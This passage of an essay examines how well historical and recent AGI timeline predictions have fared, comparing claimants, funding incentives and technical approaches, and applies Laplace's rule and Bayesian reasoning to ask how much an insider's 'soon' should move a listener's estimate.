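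## Which features of claimant, institution and approach went with error

The founders of AI expected thinking machines far too soon. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 made the opposite mistake about mathematics, predicting that AI would need about thirty years for a kind of problem it solved in less than two. To find out which people and projects tend to err in each direction, we have to compare claims made at about the same time, because a claim made nearer the event scores better regardless of the forecaster's skill. In 2001 Goertzel put AGI seven years away, and in 2009 he did so again. By the end of 2026, the ratio of actual to predicted wait is above 3.5 for the first claim and above 2.4 for the second.

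AGI hasn't arrived, so the same number of years has passed since every prediction made in a given year, and the ratio ranks those predictions only by how short a wait they gave. Comparing groups within a decade therefore shows only which groups predicted short waits and whether those waits have run out.

### The scored claims by date

The table lists the dated AGI claims and some narrower ones that help compare methods. It treats claims that were conditional on funding as if the funding had arrived.

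| Year | Claim | Approach | Asking for money for it? | Years predicted | Waiting ratio by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | Hand-written rules | No | 10 | 4.0 |
| 1958 | Good: a really useful artificial brain | Neural networks | No | 20 | Above 3.4 |
| 1959 | Bar-Hillel: a reliable reading machine | Various | No | 5 | 3.4 |
| 1960 | Simon: any human work | Hand-written rules | No | 20 | Above 3.3 |
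| 1962 | Good: machines take over science | Neural networks | No | 16 | Above 4.0 |
| 1965 | Good: an ultraintelligent machine | Neural networks | No | 35 | Above 1.7 |
| 1967 | Minsky: nearly all intellectual work | Hand-written rules | No | 25 to 30 | Above 2.3 or 1.9 |
| 1968 | Levy's opponents: a computer beats him at chess | Hand-written rules | No | 10 | 2.1 |
| 1970 | Good: an ultraintelligent machine | Neural networks | No | 24 | Above 2.3 |
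| 1972 | Median of 67 computer scientists: adult human level | Various | No | 42 | Above 1.2 |
| 1981 | Fifth Generation: accurate translation | Logic programming | State programme | 10 | 3.5 |
| 1984 | Cyc: learns by reading | Hand-coded knowledge | Industry programme | 10 | Above 4.2 |
| 1988 | Moravec: a $10 million computer as fast as a brain | Computing power | No | 22 | 0.7 |
| 1988 | Moravec: human-level robots are common | Computing power | No | 50 | Open |
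| 1996 | Yudkowsky: the Singularity | Computing power | No | 25 | Above 1.2 |
| 1999 | Legg: roughly human-level AGI | Computing power and learning | No | 26 | Above 1.0 |
| 2001 | Goertzel: Webmind's remaining team | Integrated architecture | Yes | 7 | Above 3.5 |
| 2001 | Singularity Institute: AI exceeds people | Self-improving program | Yes | 7 or 9 | Above 3.5 or 2.7 |
| 2006 | Novamente's plan | Integrated architecture | Yes | 6 | Above 3.3 |
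| 2006 | Goertzel: talk | Various | Yes | 10 | Above 2.0 |
| 2007 | Goertzel: Novamente | Integrated architecture | Yes | 5 | Above 3.8 |
| 2007 | Goertzel: the whole field | Various | Yes | 13 | Above 1.4 |
| 2009 | Goertzel: talk | Various | Yes | 7 | Above 2.4 |
| 2009 | Markram: a simulated human brain | Brain simulation | Unclear | 10 | Above 1.7 |
| 2011 | Legg: an impressive proto-AGI | Learning | Unclear | 8 | 1.3 |
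| 2024 | Median of surveyed researchers: a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Learning at scale | No | About 30 | 0.06 |

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports Huang's declaration that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, most of the lower bounds become exact figures of about the same size.

The ratios so far are similar for claims from around 1960 and from the 2000s, but the later founders allowed far less time. Simon and Good allowed 16 to 20 years for AGI in their early claims, while Goertzel and the Singularity Institute mostly allowed five to nine years for their own projects. If AGI arrived in 2040, the ratio would be 4.0 for Simon's 1960 claim and 5.7 for Novamente's 2006 plan. The project founders are therefore on course for larger errors than the founders of the field.

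Doubting AI in general did not prevent this kind of error. Bar-Hillel thought good machine translation was unattainable, yet the five-year estimate he relayed for reading machines was off by the same factor as Good's first guess.

### Who was speaking

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares the minimum probable years of four kinds of claimant. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for 13 people working specifically on AGI, 2051 for 16 other AI researchers, about 2030 for six futurists, and 2101 for six people from other backgrounds. The medians for the two groups of six are fragile because each depends only on the middle two predictions.

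The dates of the claims may explain part of the gap. For predictions made before 2000, the median was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists, but several of the AI researchers made their predictions in the field's first two decades, while many of the futurists made theirs in the 1990s. The later predictions also span at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether AGI researchers had made theirs earlier than the rest.

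Counting the years from each prediction to its forecast date, instead of using calendar years, avoids this problem. After the error about experts came to light, Stuart Armstrong recounted the predictions by group, and AI Impacts published his figures. AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away in 54 percent of their predictions, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people from other backgrounds. Half of the people from other backgrounds put AGI more than 75 years away, compared with 8 percent of AGI researchers.

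These percentages come from very few people and are consistent with counts of 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers. If the two groups had the same outlook, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in nine.

Better evidence comes from people who answered the same question at about the same time. In Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012, the median answer was 2031 among AGI researchers and 2062 among other AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found a smaller difference when they polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040 among 72 people who had attended AGI conferences and 2050 among 29 of the hundred most cited authors in AI.

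On Müller and Bostrom's other measures, the conference participants and the top authors nearly agreed. Their medians were 2022 and 2024 for a 10 percent chance, and 2065 and 2070 for a 90 percent chance. The mean years for a 50 percent chance were 2073 and 2072, because both groups included people who gave extremely late dates. Response rates may have narrowed or widened the gap, since 65 percent of the conference participants replied but only 29 percent of the top authors did. AGI researchers seem to expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers do, and the difference remains in the same-date comparison, but it could be anywhere from ten to thirty years.

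Whether an earlier predicted date is less accurate than a later one depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose everyone in AI Impacts' collection spoke in 2011, with AGI researchers predicting a wait of 22 years and other AI researchers 40. If AGI arrives in 2030, the ratios of actual to predicted wait will be 0.86 and 0.48, and the AGI researchers will have been much closer. If it arrives in 2060, the ratios will be 2.2 and 1.2, and the other researchers will have been closer. If it arrives in about 2041, the two groups will be equally far off by this measure, in opposite directions.

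A survey by Walsh (2017) contradicts the finding that people outside the field expect AGI latest. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* reports the answers of 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and about 500 readers of a news article on AI's victory at poker to Müller and Bostrom's question. The readers' median year for a 50 percent chance was 2039, compared with 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the robotics experts. For a 90 percent chance, the readers said 2060 and both groups of experts said later than 2100. People who follow a link from such an article probably expect more of AI than the general public does, but 500 of them are still better evidence about outsiders than six people who chose to publish a prediction.

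### Volunteered dates and solicited ones

Public statements give dates for AGI about a decade earlier than surveys do, though AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the gap at slightly less. One likely reason is that someone who expects AGI in ten years has more cause to warn the public than someone who expects it in a hundred.

The topic can also filter out late dates. If ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AGI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will describe it and the others will have no reason to mention it. A collector who reads all ten books will find only the early dates. MIRI's collectors introduced a similar bias when they recorded Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 but left out Mitchell Kapor's bet against it.

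This pattern appears in both periods with same-date evidence. The computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were more cautious than the people who had recently published predictions. In 2006, when Novamente was offering investors human-level AI within six years, a poll was taken at a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. Müller and Bostrom obtained the results. Of the 123 people who answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, nine chose a date within 25 years, 50 chose more than 50 years, and another 50 chose "never".

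Even AGI researchers gave more cautious forecasts when surveyed. In 2009, the year of his second seven-year claim, Goertzel helped survey 21 people at an AGI conference. Their median year for an even chance of passing the Turing test was 2040, and for Nobel-level research it was 2045. Chatbots passed a short version of the Turing test between 2023 and 2025, which would make the ratio of actual to predicted wait about 0.5. Requiring a longer test would raise that ratio, but these supposed optimists probably still predicted this milestone too late.

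Age made no visible difference to predictions. The Maes–Garreau law, named by the journalist Kevin Kelly, is the idea that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from death, which would mean older people predict shorter waits. In AI Impacts' collection, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017. A few extremely late dates can mask a modest correlation, but a strong one should have been visible.

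### Who chooses to build AGI

Founders of AGI projects could, as a group, predict AGI far too early even if people's guesses were unbiased overall. Suppose AGI is 40 years away and informed people's guesses follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 40 years, and the natural logarithms of the guesses have a standard deviation of 0.8. Half the guesses are then too early and half too late, and about two thirds fall between 18 and 89 years.

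If only the most optimistic 5 percent start projects, the cutoff is a forecast of 40 × e^(−1.645 × 0.8), or about 10.7 years. The median founder is at the 2.5th percentile of everyone's guesses and expects AGI in 40 × e^(−1.96 × 0.8), or about 8.3 years. The actual wait is 40 years, which is 4.8 times as long. Among everyone else, the median guess rises only from 40 years to 42, so a survey of them would look nearly unbiased.

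The size of the effect depends on how much people disagree. With a spread of 0.4, a typical founder would expect AGI in 18 years and the ratio would be 2.2. The 1972 survey suggests that 0.8 is realistic, because its answers fit a median of about 40 years with a spread of roughly 0.6 to 1.1, depending on which answers are used to estimate it. Selection alone could therefore explain errors as large as those in the table, but we can't tell whether it did, because nobody knows what share of optimists start projects.

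AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies the same reasoning to whole fields. Optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and the most optimistic of those are more likely to work on AGI. AI Impacts thinks the resulting bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups' predicted dates, so it puts the difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers at no more than about two decades. It also expects a gap of several decades between AI researchers and everyone else, but Walsh's readers gave earlier dates than the experts did. The effect should be weaker for explicitly calculated predictions, since an optimist and a pessimist who extend the same trend will get the same year.

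AI Impacts concedes that expertise could also explain the differences. People may join a field early because they understand something that others don't. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls several people who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Matthews thought this was a bad bet at the time but now thinks it succeeded spectacularly. These examples are people whose bets succeeded, and they could bet that AI would matter without predicting when. Still, the examples are a reason not to treat optimism as proof of poor judgement.

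Technical expertise may not help much in predicting when AGI will arrive. Armstrong and colleagues draw on research that finds experts judge best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, especially if they can break the problem into parts. Nobody has built an AGI, so nobody has learned from experience how long it takes.

Armstrong and colleagues use the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 to illustrate the difficulty. Its organisers included Claude Shannon and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. They divided the problem sensibly and had a long record of reducing complicated questions to simple models that worked. A careful listener would have trusted them over Dreyfus, who had no background in computing. Yet Dreyfus gave the better account of how hard the work would be. This is only one case, though, and people remember it partly because the outsider was right.

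### Money, deadlines and attachment to a design

Between 1996 and 2009, people asking for money predicted much shorter waits than those who weren't. Goertzel and the Singularity Institute predicted success for their own projects in five to nine years, while Yudkowsky in 1996 and Legg in 1999 predicted waits of about 25 years. Around 1960, neither Good in his lecture nor Simon in his book was asking for money for his own project, but both were too early by a factor of more than three, so fundraising can't be necessary for a large error.

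The comparison for the 2000s also rests on only three people, and Yudkowsky is on both sides of it. His case is informative because the same person changed his prediction, moving his date from 2021 to about 2008 or 2010 after he had founded an institute and settled on a design. Legg worked at Webmind with Goertzel and knew its program, but by his own later account he was predicting 2025 when Goertzel was predicting 2008 at the latest. The most obvious difference between them is that Goertzel had designed the system and needed someone to pay for it.

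We can't use either pair to separate the need for money from belief in the design. Someone who sincerely expects to finish in seven years has good reason to look for investors, so the short timeline may have led to the fundraising.

Research on ordinary businesses suggests that founders would be overoptimistic even if they had no investors to persuade. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analysed a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81 percent put their own business's odds of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33 percent put them at 10 in 10. Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of new businesses last five years under the same owner.

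On average, the owners put the chance of success at 8.1 in 10 for their own business and 5.9 in 10 for any business like it. If they had judged well, the two averages should have been about equal. Their confidence also had little to do with how well prepared they were. Nine factors, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1 percent of the variation in confidence. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the attractions of an option once they have chosen it. Nearly half of these owners ran shops, whose prospects are much easier to judge than an AI project's, so the study can show that optimism is common among founders but not how large it is in AI.

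Goertzel made a similar distinction in his 2007 address. He estimated five years for his own project, 13 for the whole field and about 33 for engineers who copied the brain. These estimates don't contradict one another because they assume different conditions, but they were longer the further the work was from his own design. Armstrong and colleagues cite research in which people estimated the length of projects quite well when they weren't directly involved. That would support the view that people attached to a design predict earlier dates, although the direct evidence for AGI is little more than the cases of Goertzel and Yudkowsky.

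Commercial interest can affect the standard a claimant uses for AGI as well as the date they give. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang's earlier 2026 declaration cited the popularity of AI agents. Popularity is a much easier test to pass than the ability to do the full range of intellectual work.

Fixed-term programmes have a poor record, but state funding doesn't seem to be the reason. The Japanese government funded the Fifth Generation project, while Cyc began in a consortium of companies, and both missed their ten-year goals for language by a factor of about 3.5 or more. Markram also predicted ten years, and the European programme that later funded him ran for ten. A round number that suits a budget is probably a poor estimate of how long an unsolved problem will take. But Simon and Newell chose ten years for chess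 with no programme to fit, and three programmes are too few to tell whether a fixed term makes the estimate worse.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist MacKenzie (1998) asked in *The Certainty Trough* how close knowledge of a technology affects people's confidence in it. The people who produce the knowledge are often rather uncertain, because they know its weak points. Uncertainty is lowest, forming the "trough", among those who use or sponsor the technology without having built it. It rises again among people who are further away and distrust the technology.

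Some of AI's history fits this pattern. During the 1980s boom, researchers who had been in the field for years were uneasy while companies rushed to buy expert systems. But the project founders of 2001, Yudkowsky and Goertzel, don't fit it. They knew their own designs better than anyone else and were more confident than nearly everyone else. One explanation is that engineers who work on an existing technology have seen it fail, whereas there was no AGI whose failures the founders could study.

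Myanna Lahsen found other limits to MacKenzie's idea when she observed and interviewed climate modellers. She concluded that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. It was also hard to tell producers from users. Founders of AGI projects are hard to classify for the same reason, because they design the system and also have to sell it. The trough might still describe the difference between an AI company's executives and its engineers, but the old claims are no test of this because they come almost entirely from founders and prominent researchers.

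*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Language models drafted most of this RAND report and people checked it, so it's best treated as a summary of expert opinion. But the disagreement between Legg and Goertzel is an early example of the pattern, and it limits how much anyone can infer from a speaker's job alone.

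### Technical approach

Only some technical approaches overlapped in time. Around 1960, Good backed neural networks and Simon backed rule-based programs, and their errors were about the same size.

We can't fairly compare hand-coding knowledge with extrapolating computing power using these 1980s forecasts. Lenat's forecast for Cyc, which relied on hand-coded knowledge, has a ratio above 4.2, far worse than the 0.7 for Moravec's hardware forecast. But Lenat was predicting an ability, while Moravec was predicting a machine's speed, which was much easier to predict. We also can't compare AGI dates from the two approaches, because the three that Muehlhauser reports from MIRI's search for 1971 to 1992 all came from extrapolating computing power.

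The comparison is fairer for 1996 to 2009. Goertzel's integrated architectures combined separate parts for reasoning, language, memory and learning in one system. His claims for them have ratios above 3.3, while Yudkowsky's 1996 extrapolation has a ratio above 1.2 and Legg's forecast has one above 1.0. Both of these forecasters arrived at the 2020s from a trend in computing power, whereas a founder's date depended on when he expected to finish his own program.

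Integrated architectures are also unusually hard to schedule. A system with 5 parts has 10 pairs that might interfere, and one with 20 parts has 190. A team can get every part working separately and still have most of the difficult work left, as happened at Webmind. Counting Cyc's facts or de Garis's artificial neurons was no better as a measure of progress, because nobody knew how many would be enough.

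There is less evidence on brain simulation. Markram's claim has a ratio above 1.7, and de Garis missed a size target. Müller and Bostrom found that 46 percent of the AGI conference participants thought whole brain emulation might contribute most to human-level machines, but none of the most cited AI authors who replied thought so. The two groups disagreed much less about dates.

Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave. If some approaches made people optimistic, a poll of 170 people should have shown some sign of it. However, respondents could choose several approaches, and most weren't running a company that depended on one of them. The large errors of the 2000s may therefore have had more to do with founders having a design of their own than with the kind of design it was, though a handful of founders is too few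 to settle the matter.

Extrapolation has its own weakness, which Armstrong and colleagues explain by distinguishing grind from insight. Grind is steady work that is fairly sure to reach a goal if enough people do it, and its pace is often predictable. Insight requires an idea that nobody has yet had. Moravec could forecast computing power because it improved through grind, but neither he nor Legg could calculate when researchers would have the ideas needed to use it. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues chose the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, and AI proved it twelve years later.

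Developers who rely on training large networks on large amounts of data have a better measure of progress than Lenat had. Sarma and colleagues note that scaling laws have held with some regularity. These formulas describe how a network's errors on its training task fall as developers add computing power and data, but they don't specify what level of performance would amount to AGI.

Deep learning has produced few old AGI claims to score, because OpenAI's founders avoided giving dates, and many of the errors about it were in the opposite direction. Müller and Bostrom's poll, taken just as deep learning was beginning to overtake other methods, asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. About 40 percent of respondents chose artificial neural networks and 36 percent chose large datasets, while cognitive science came first with 48 percent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022)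 reports a 2019 survey that included some of the machine-learning specialists who had answered the 2016 survey. These repeat respondents had moved their forecasts for human-level AI later, although the overall results of the two surveys did not differ significantly.

GPT-3 appeared the next year. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Working in machine learning during those years evidently did not lead people to expect too much of it. However, most of the specialists in these surveys weren't running a project to build AGI, so we can't infer from their caution whether the founders of such projects were still predicting AGI too early.

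## What a run of failed predictions can and cannot prove

Insiders have said many times that AGI was near, and they were wrong. People who distrust today's dates for AGI can argue that today's insiders are making the same kind of claim, so they will probably be wrong too. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a narrower version of this argument, noting that some of the people who now give early dates have done so before.

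### The two premises

Insiders' past near-term claims failed even by a generous threshold for AGI, because nearly all of the predicted dates passed before 2023, when chatbots could first be mistaken for people.

But there are fewer clear failures than their fame suggests. Good, whose dates are widely quoted, wasn't building a machine. Minsky denied making the eight-year claim attributed to him, and most of Goertzel's claims depended on money he didn't get. Simon's is the clearest remaining case, and Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* strengthens it with two more statements he made in 1960. Simon wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". He also expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving and information-handling "within the next decade", which gives a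 waiting ratio above 6.6. These statements make it harder to argue that Simon had something less than AGI in mind, but they don't add a second claimant, because they come from the same man in the same year.

The premise that today's claims resemble the old ones has some statistical support. Armstrong and Sotala saw an "uncanny similarity" between failed predictions and newer ones, although only predictions with short waits could have failed by then. Bostrom suggests a cause in *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that the expected date has receded by a year every year since the 1940s, and that twenty years is a convenient distance because it is close enough to get attention but far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong. A date chosen for these reasons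 would not help predict when AGI will arrive.

This explanation fits Simon better than it fits the project founders of the 2000s, who mostly gave five to nine years, or Huang, who says AGI is already here. Bostrom also observes that most technologies that will have a big impact within five or ten years are already in limited use. In 2007 Novamente was learning to play fetch in a simulated world, whereas today's leading models are in wide use, so a five-year claim is more credible now than it was then. But this test isn't demanding, since expert systems were also in use in 1984 and did not lead to AGI.

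Even if both premises are true, they show only that today's dates will probably be wrong. A prediction of 2027 fails if AGI arrives in 2029. Communications of the ACM points out that people in the same era also made overoptimistic predictions about computer graphics and databases, which engineers eventually surpassed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain of any AI timeline, which is a reason to doubt late dates as well as early ones.

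### Why failures come first

Until AGI arrives, every prediction that it would arrive by a date that has passed is false. An unbroken run of failures would therefore precede AGI whenever it came. Whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2100, the list of expired predictions in December 2026 is the same, and every prediction on it has failed. Simon's error about 1980 follows from the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet, so it can't help anyone choose between 2028 and 2100.

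By 1878 inventors had been making electric lamps for decades, but none lasted long enough to sell. Edison demonstrated a practical one the next year. Inventors have also been trying to build perpetual motion machines for centuries, and they will go on failing. In 1878 the two runs of failure looked much the same, and people could tell them apart only by knowing something about filaments and the conservation of energy.

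The same problem makes a skeptic's record look better than it is. Someone who predicted every January since 1956 that AGI would not arrive that year would have been right every time, and would stay right until the year it arrived. Muehlhauser found that studies of long-range forecasts rarely include a simple baseline like this. Without one, readers can easily mistake a long run of correct denials for insight.

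Seventy years of work without an AGI suggest that it is hard to build, regardless of what anyone predicted. The failed predictions also show how readily insiders said "soon" when AGI was decades away.

### Twenty claims or six decades

Forecasters often use a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to estimate the chance of an event from past results. If S out of T trials have succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is (S + 1)/(T + 2). Laplace derived this by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, then adjusting for the results. This in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones, so an event that has never happened still gets some chance.

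Suppose insiders have made twenty ten-year claims about AGI, covering only six decades in total, and all of them have failed. If AGI had arrived in 1975, all the claims covering that year would have come true together, because they were about the same event. The failures therefore amount to six failed decades, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI in the next decade at 1/8, or 12.5 percent. Treating each claim as a separate trial would give 1/22, or 4.5 percent.

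If each claim is counted separately, the estimate depends on how many people made predictions. If another twenty people had made the same ten-year prediction in the 1960s, the estimate would fall from 1/22 to 1/42, although nobody would have learned anything more about how hard AGI is. Real collections have this problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the AI Impacts collection came from three groups, and Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the earlier MIRI data counted at least five people more than once. Separate counting would make more sense if twenty researchers had predicted twenty unrelated inventions, because each failure would then be a separate test of their judgement.

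Treating a decade as one trial is also arbitrary. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists studying a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One counts the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 1/3 chance of an earthquake. The other counts ten separate years and gets 10/21, or 48 percent. Sevilla and Erdil solve this by dividing time into ever smaller pieces. For an event that hasn't happened in T years, the chance that it happens in the next t years is then t/(T + t). After sixty years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next ten is 10/70, or 14.3 percent, close to the 12.5 percent from counting decades. With a record this long, the unit of time matters much less than the mistake of counting people as trials.

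A more serious problem with Laplace's rule is that it implies early success is likely, which is rarely true of ambitious research projects. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applied the rule to the years from the Dartmouth workshop to 2020 and got a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers starting in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten.

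Davidson preferred to start from a much lower chance, such as 1 in 300 for the first year, which gives even odds of success within about 300 years. After 64 years of failure, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4 percent. He combined several versions of the model to get a central estimate of 8 percent and a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

How much the failures matter depends on that starting point. Under Laplace's rule, 64 failures cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, a factor of 33. If the starting chance is 1 in 300, the same failures reduce it by less than a fifth. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries should hardly be surprised that it hasn't arrived in 64 years. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. In his model, putting the chance of AGI by that date much below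 5 percent requires mainly a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's model, objected that there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI, so its probability of success is useless for judging later trials. Davidson can avoid most of this objection by describing his starting point as a guess about the total wait for AGI, which is still only a guess but is meaningful without any trials.

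Davidson also measured effort by the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems instead of by years. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4 percent to 15 because developers were increasing that power very quickly. If computing power is the better measure, the failures of the 1960s are weak evidence, since researchers then had too little of it to make a serious attempt. None of these versions uses evidence about how capable AI has become. Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI, but given the systems of 2026 it probably makes them too low.

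### Whether this time is different

A difference between past and present claims matters only if it removes a reason the old ones failed. Bostrom's main reason is that the technical problems proved harder than the pioneers foresaw. One of these was the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill pointed to. In a simple logical system with five axioms, a program that tries every combination has 3,125 to check for a five-line proof and about 9 × 10³⁴ for a fifty-line one. Communications of the ACM recounts that researchers later found many of AI's central problems to be "NP-complete" or worse, meaning that no known method solves them quickly in every case. The mathematics is as hard as it was, but AI now writes proofs far longer than fifty lines because trained networks narrow the search, as AlphaGo's did.

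Today's insiders would also need a measure of progress that tracks ability, which Lenat lacked when he counted Cyc's statements. Their systems would need to succeed at tasks they weren't trained for, and the insiders' short-range forecasts would need to come true.

There is some evidence that people who expect AI to transform society have made good short-term forecasts. Matthews considers the predictions that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025 very accurate, though they expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews reports that the total was heading for $650 to $700 billion. Goertzel had no such successes to cite in 2001. But Matthews chose forecasters whose judgement he already trusted, and he mentions that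 the speculation of the Extropians, a group of 1990s futurists, went badly wrong. Spending is also poor evidence that AGI is near, since investors can be wrong too.

The usual reply to the claim that this time is different is that every generation thought that about its own case. The first generation of AI researchers had good grounds. Newell, Simon and Shaw's program, the Logic Theorist, proved most of the theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics, and found one proof more elegant than the original. McCarthy later called this the "Look, Ma, no hands!" era. When critics said that no machine could ever do a certain thing, researchers would build one that did it in a simplified setting, or "microworld". These successes were real, but the methods didn't extend to harder problems.

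The failure of early AI forecasts was not easy to foresee. Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus's criticisms compelling in 1965, but he can't be sure, because he read them knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

The reply is a good reason to give little weight to insiders' feeling that things have changed, since they would probably feel that way whether or not it was true. But it can't show that nothing has changed, because the generation that does build AGI will also say its case is different, and skeptics will be able to give the same reply. Judging the claim therefore requires looking at the differences themselves. Mathematics could be a modern microworld, because proofs are so easy to check. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games and ordinary office software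 are evidence that progress extends beyond mathematics, but its unreliability on long tasks is a reason to doubt that it will soon be able to do everything.

### How often insiders say "soon"

The most useful thing for a listener to know is how much likelier insiders are to say "soon" when AGI is near than when it is far away. Suppose "near" means within 20 years, and the listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI is near. An insider then says "soon". If insiders say this with a probability of 0.9 when AGI is near and 0.6 when it is far, the chance that it is near becomes

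(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18/0.66, or 27 percent.

If insiders say AGI is near with a probability of only 0.1 when it is far, the chance that it is near, given that they say so, becomes 0.18/0.26, or 69 percent. The same statement is much stronger evidence from people who seldom raise false alarms.

If insiders say "soon" equally often whether AGI is near or far, the listener's estimate stays at 20 percent. At worst, past failures show that insiders' dates are uninformative, which is no reason to think AGI less likely than before. The estimate should fall below 20 percent only if insiders say "soon" more often when AGI is far away than when it is near. That could happen if developers became secretive as they approached success, but the failed predictions are not evidence that they do.

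We can estimate only the false-alarm figure from history. AGI had not arrived by December 2026, so it was at least 20 years away for everyone who spoke before the end of 2006. We have no statements from a time when we know AGI was near, so the 0.9 is an assumption.

The scarcity of AGI predictions after 1973 is evidence that insiders don't always predict that AGI is coming soon. MIRI's search found only three dated predictions from 1971 to 1992. A shortage of researchers wasn't the cause, since membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, according to Communications of the ACM.

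Some researchers may have kept quiet to protect their reputations. McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of crackpottery". People who kept quiet for that reason would do so even if AGI were near. Suppose embarrassment halved the probability that a researcher says "soon", from 0.9 to 0.45 when AGI is near and from 0.6 to 0.3 when it isn't. A researcher who did say "soon" would still raise the listener's estimate that AGI is near to 27 percent. Silence makes insiders more credible only to the extent that it came from seeing how hard the work was. Hillis's account of methods failing on larger problems suggests that this was at least part of the reason.

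Surveys are better evidence, because people answer them whether or not they want to publicize their views. In 1972, 27 percent of the computer scientists surveyed expected human-level machines within 20 years. At the 2006 conference, about 7 percent of those who answered expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence within 25 years. These false-alarm rates are far below 0.6. Founders of AGI projects probably have a much higher rate, since people who expect a long wait seldom start such projects.

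But researchers who seldom raise false alarms may also fail to notice when AGI is near. Nearly all the respondents in Etzioni's 2016 survey put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out. BioEdge (2025) quotes one who wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." If it arrives before 2041, nearly all of them will have been wrong. Suppose researchers like these have a 30 percent chance of saying "soon" when AGI is near and a 27 percent chance when it is far. Hearing one of them say it would then raise the estimated probability that AGI is near from 20 percent to just 22 percent.

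Agreement among insiders is weaker evidence when their predictions are not independent. If each insider has a 90 percent chance of saying "soon" when AGI is near and a 60 percent chance when it is not, five such predictions, treated as independent, raise a listener's estimate that AGI is near from 20 percent to 65 percent. If all five insiders rely on the same results and talk to one another, the right figure could be close to the 27 percent that a single prediction would justify. Anyone who counts twenty failed predictions as only six independent ones should discount overlap among new predictions in the same way.

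## How to weigh a new date given by an insider

People usually have to judge an insider's date years before it arrives. They can still work out how much it should change their own estimates by establishing exactly what the speaker said, deciding what kind of claim it is, looking up the speaker's earlier dates, considering what the speaker knows and stands to gain, and turning the single date into a range.

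### The wording and the threshold

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months. Taylor marks this false "in the relevant sense", and AI Forecast Ledger also counts it as a miss. Both verdicts seem fair, but the claim is vague enough that a defender could dispute them. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and 90 percent of the lines isn't 90 percent of the work, since a programmer may accept hundreds of routine lines from an AI and then spend the day on ten important ones.

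That year Mark Zuckerberg made a similar claim that is easier to check for anyone with access to Meta's records. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for a group of projects inside Meta, and said he didn't mean autocomplete.

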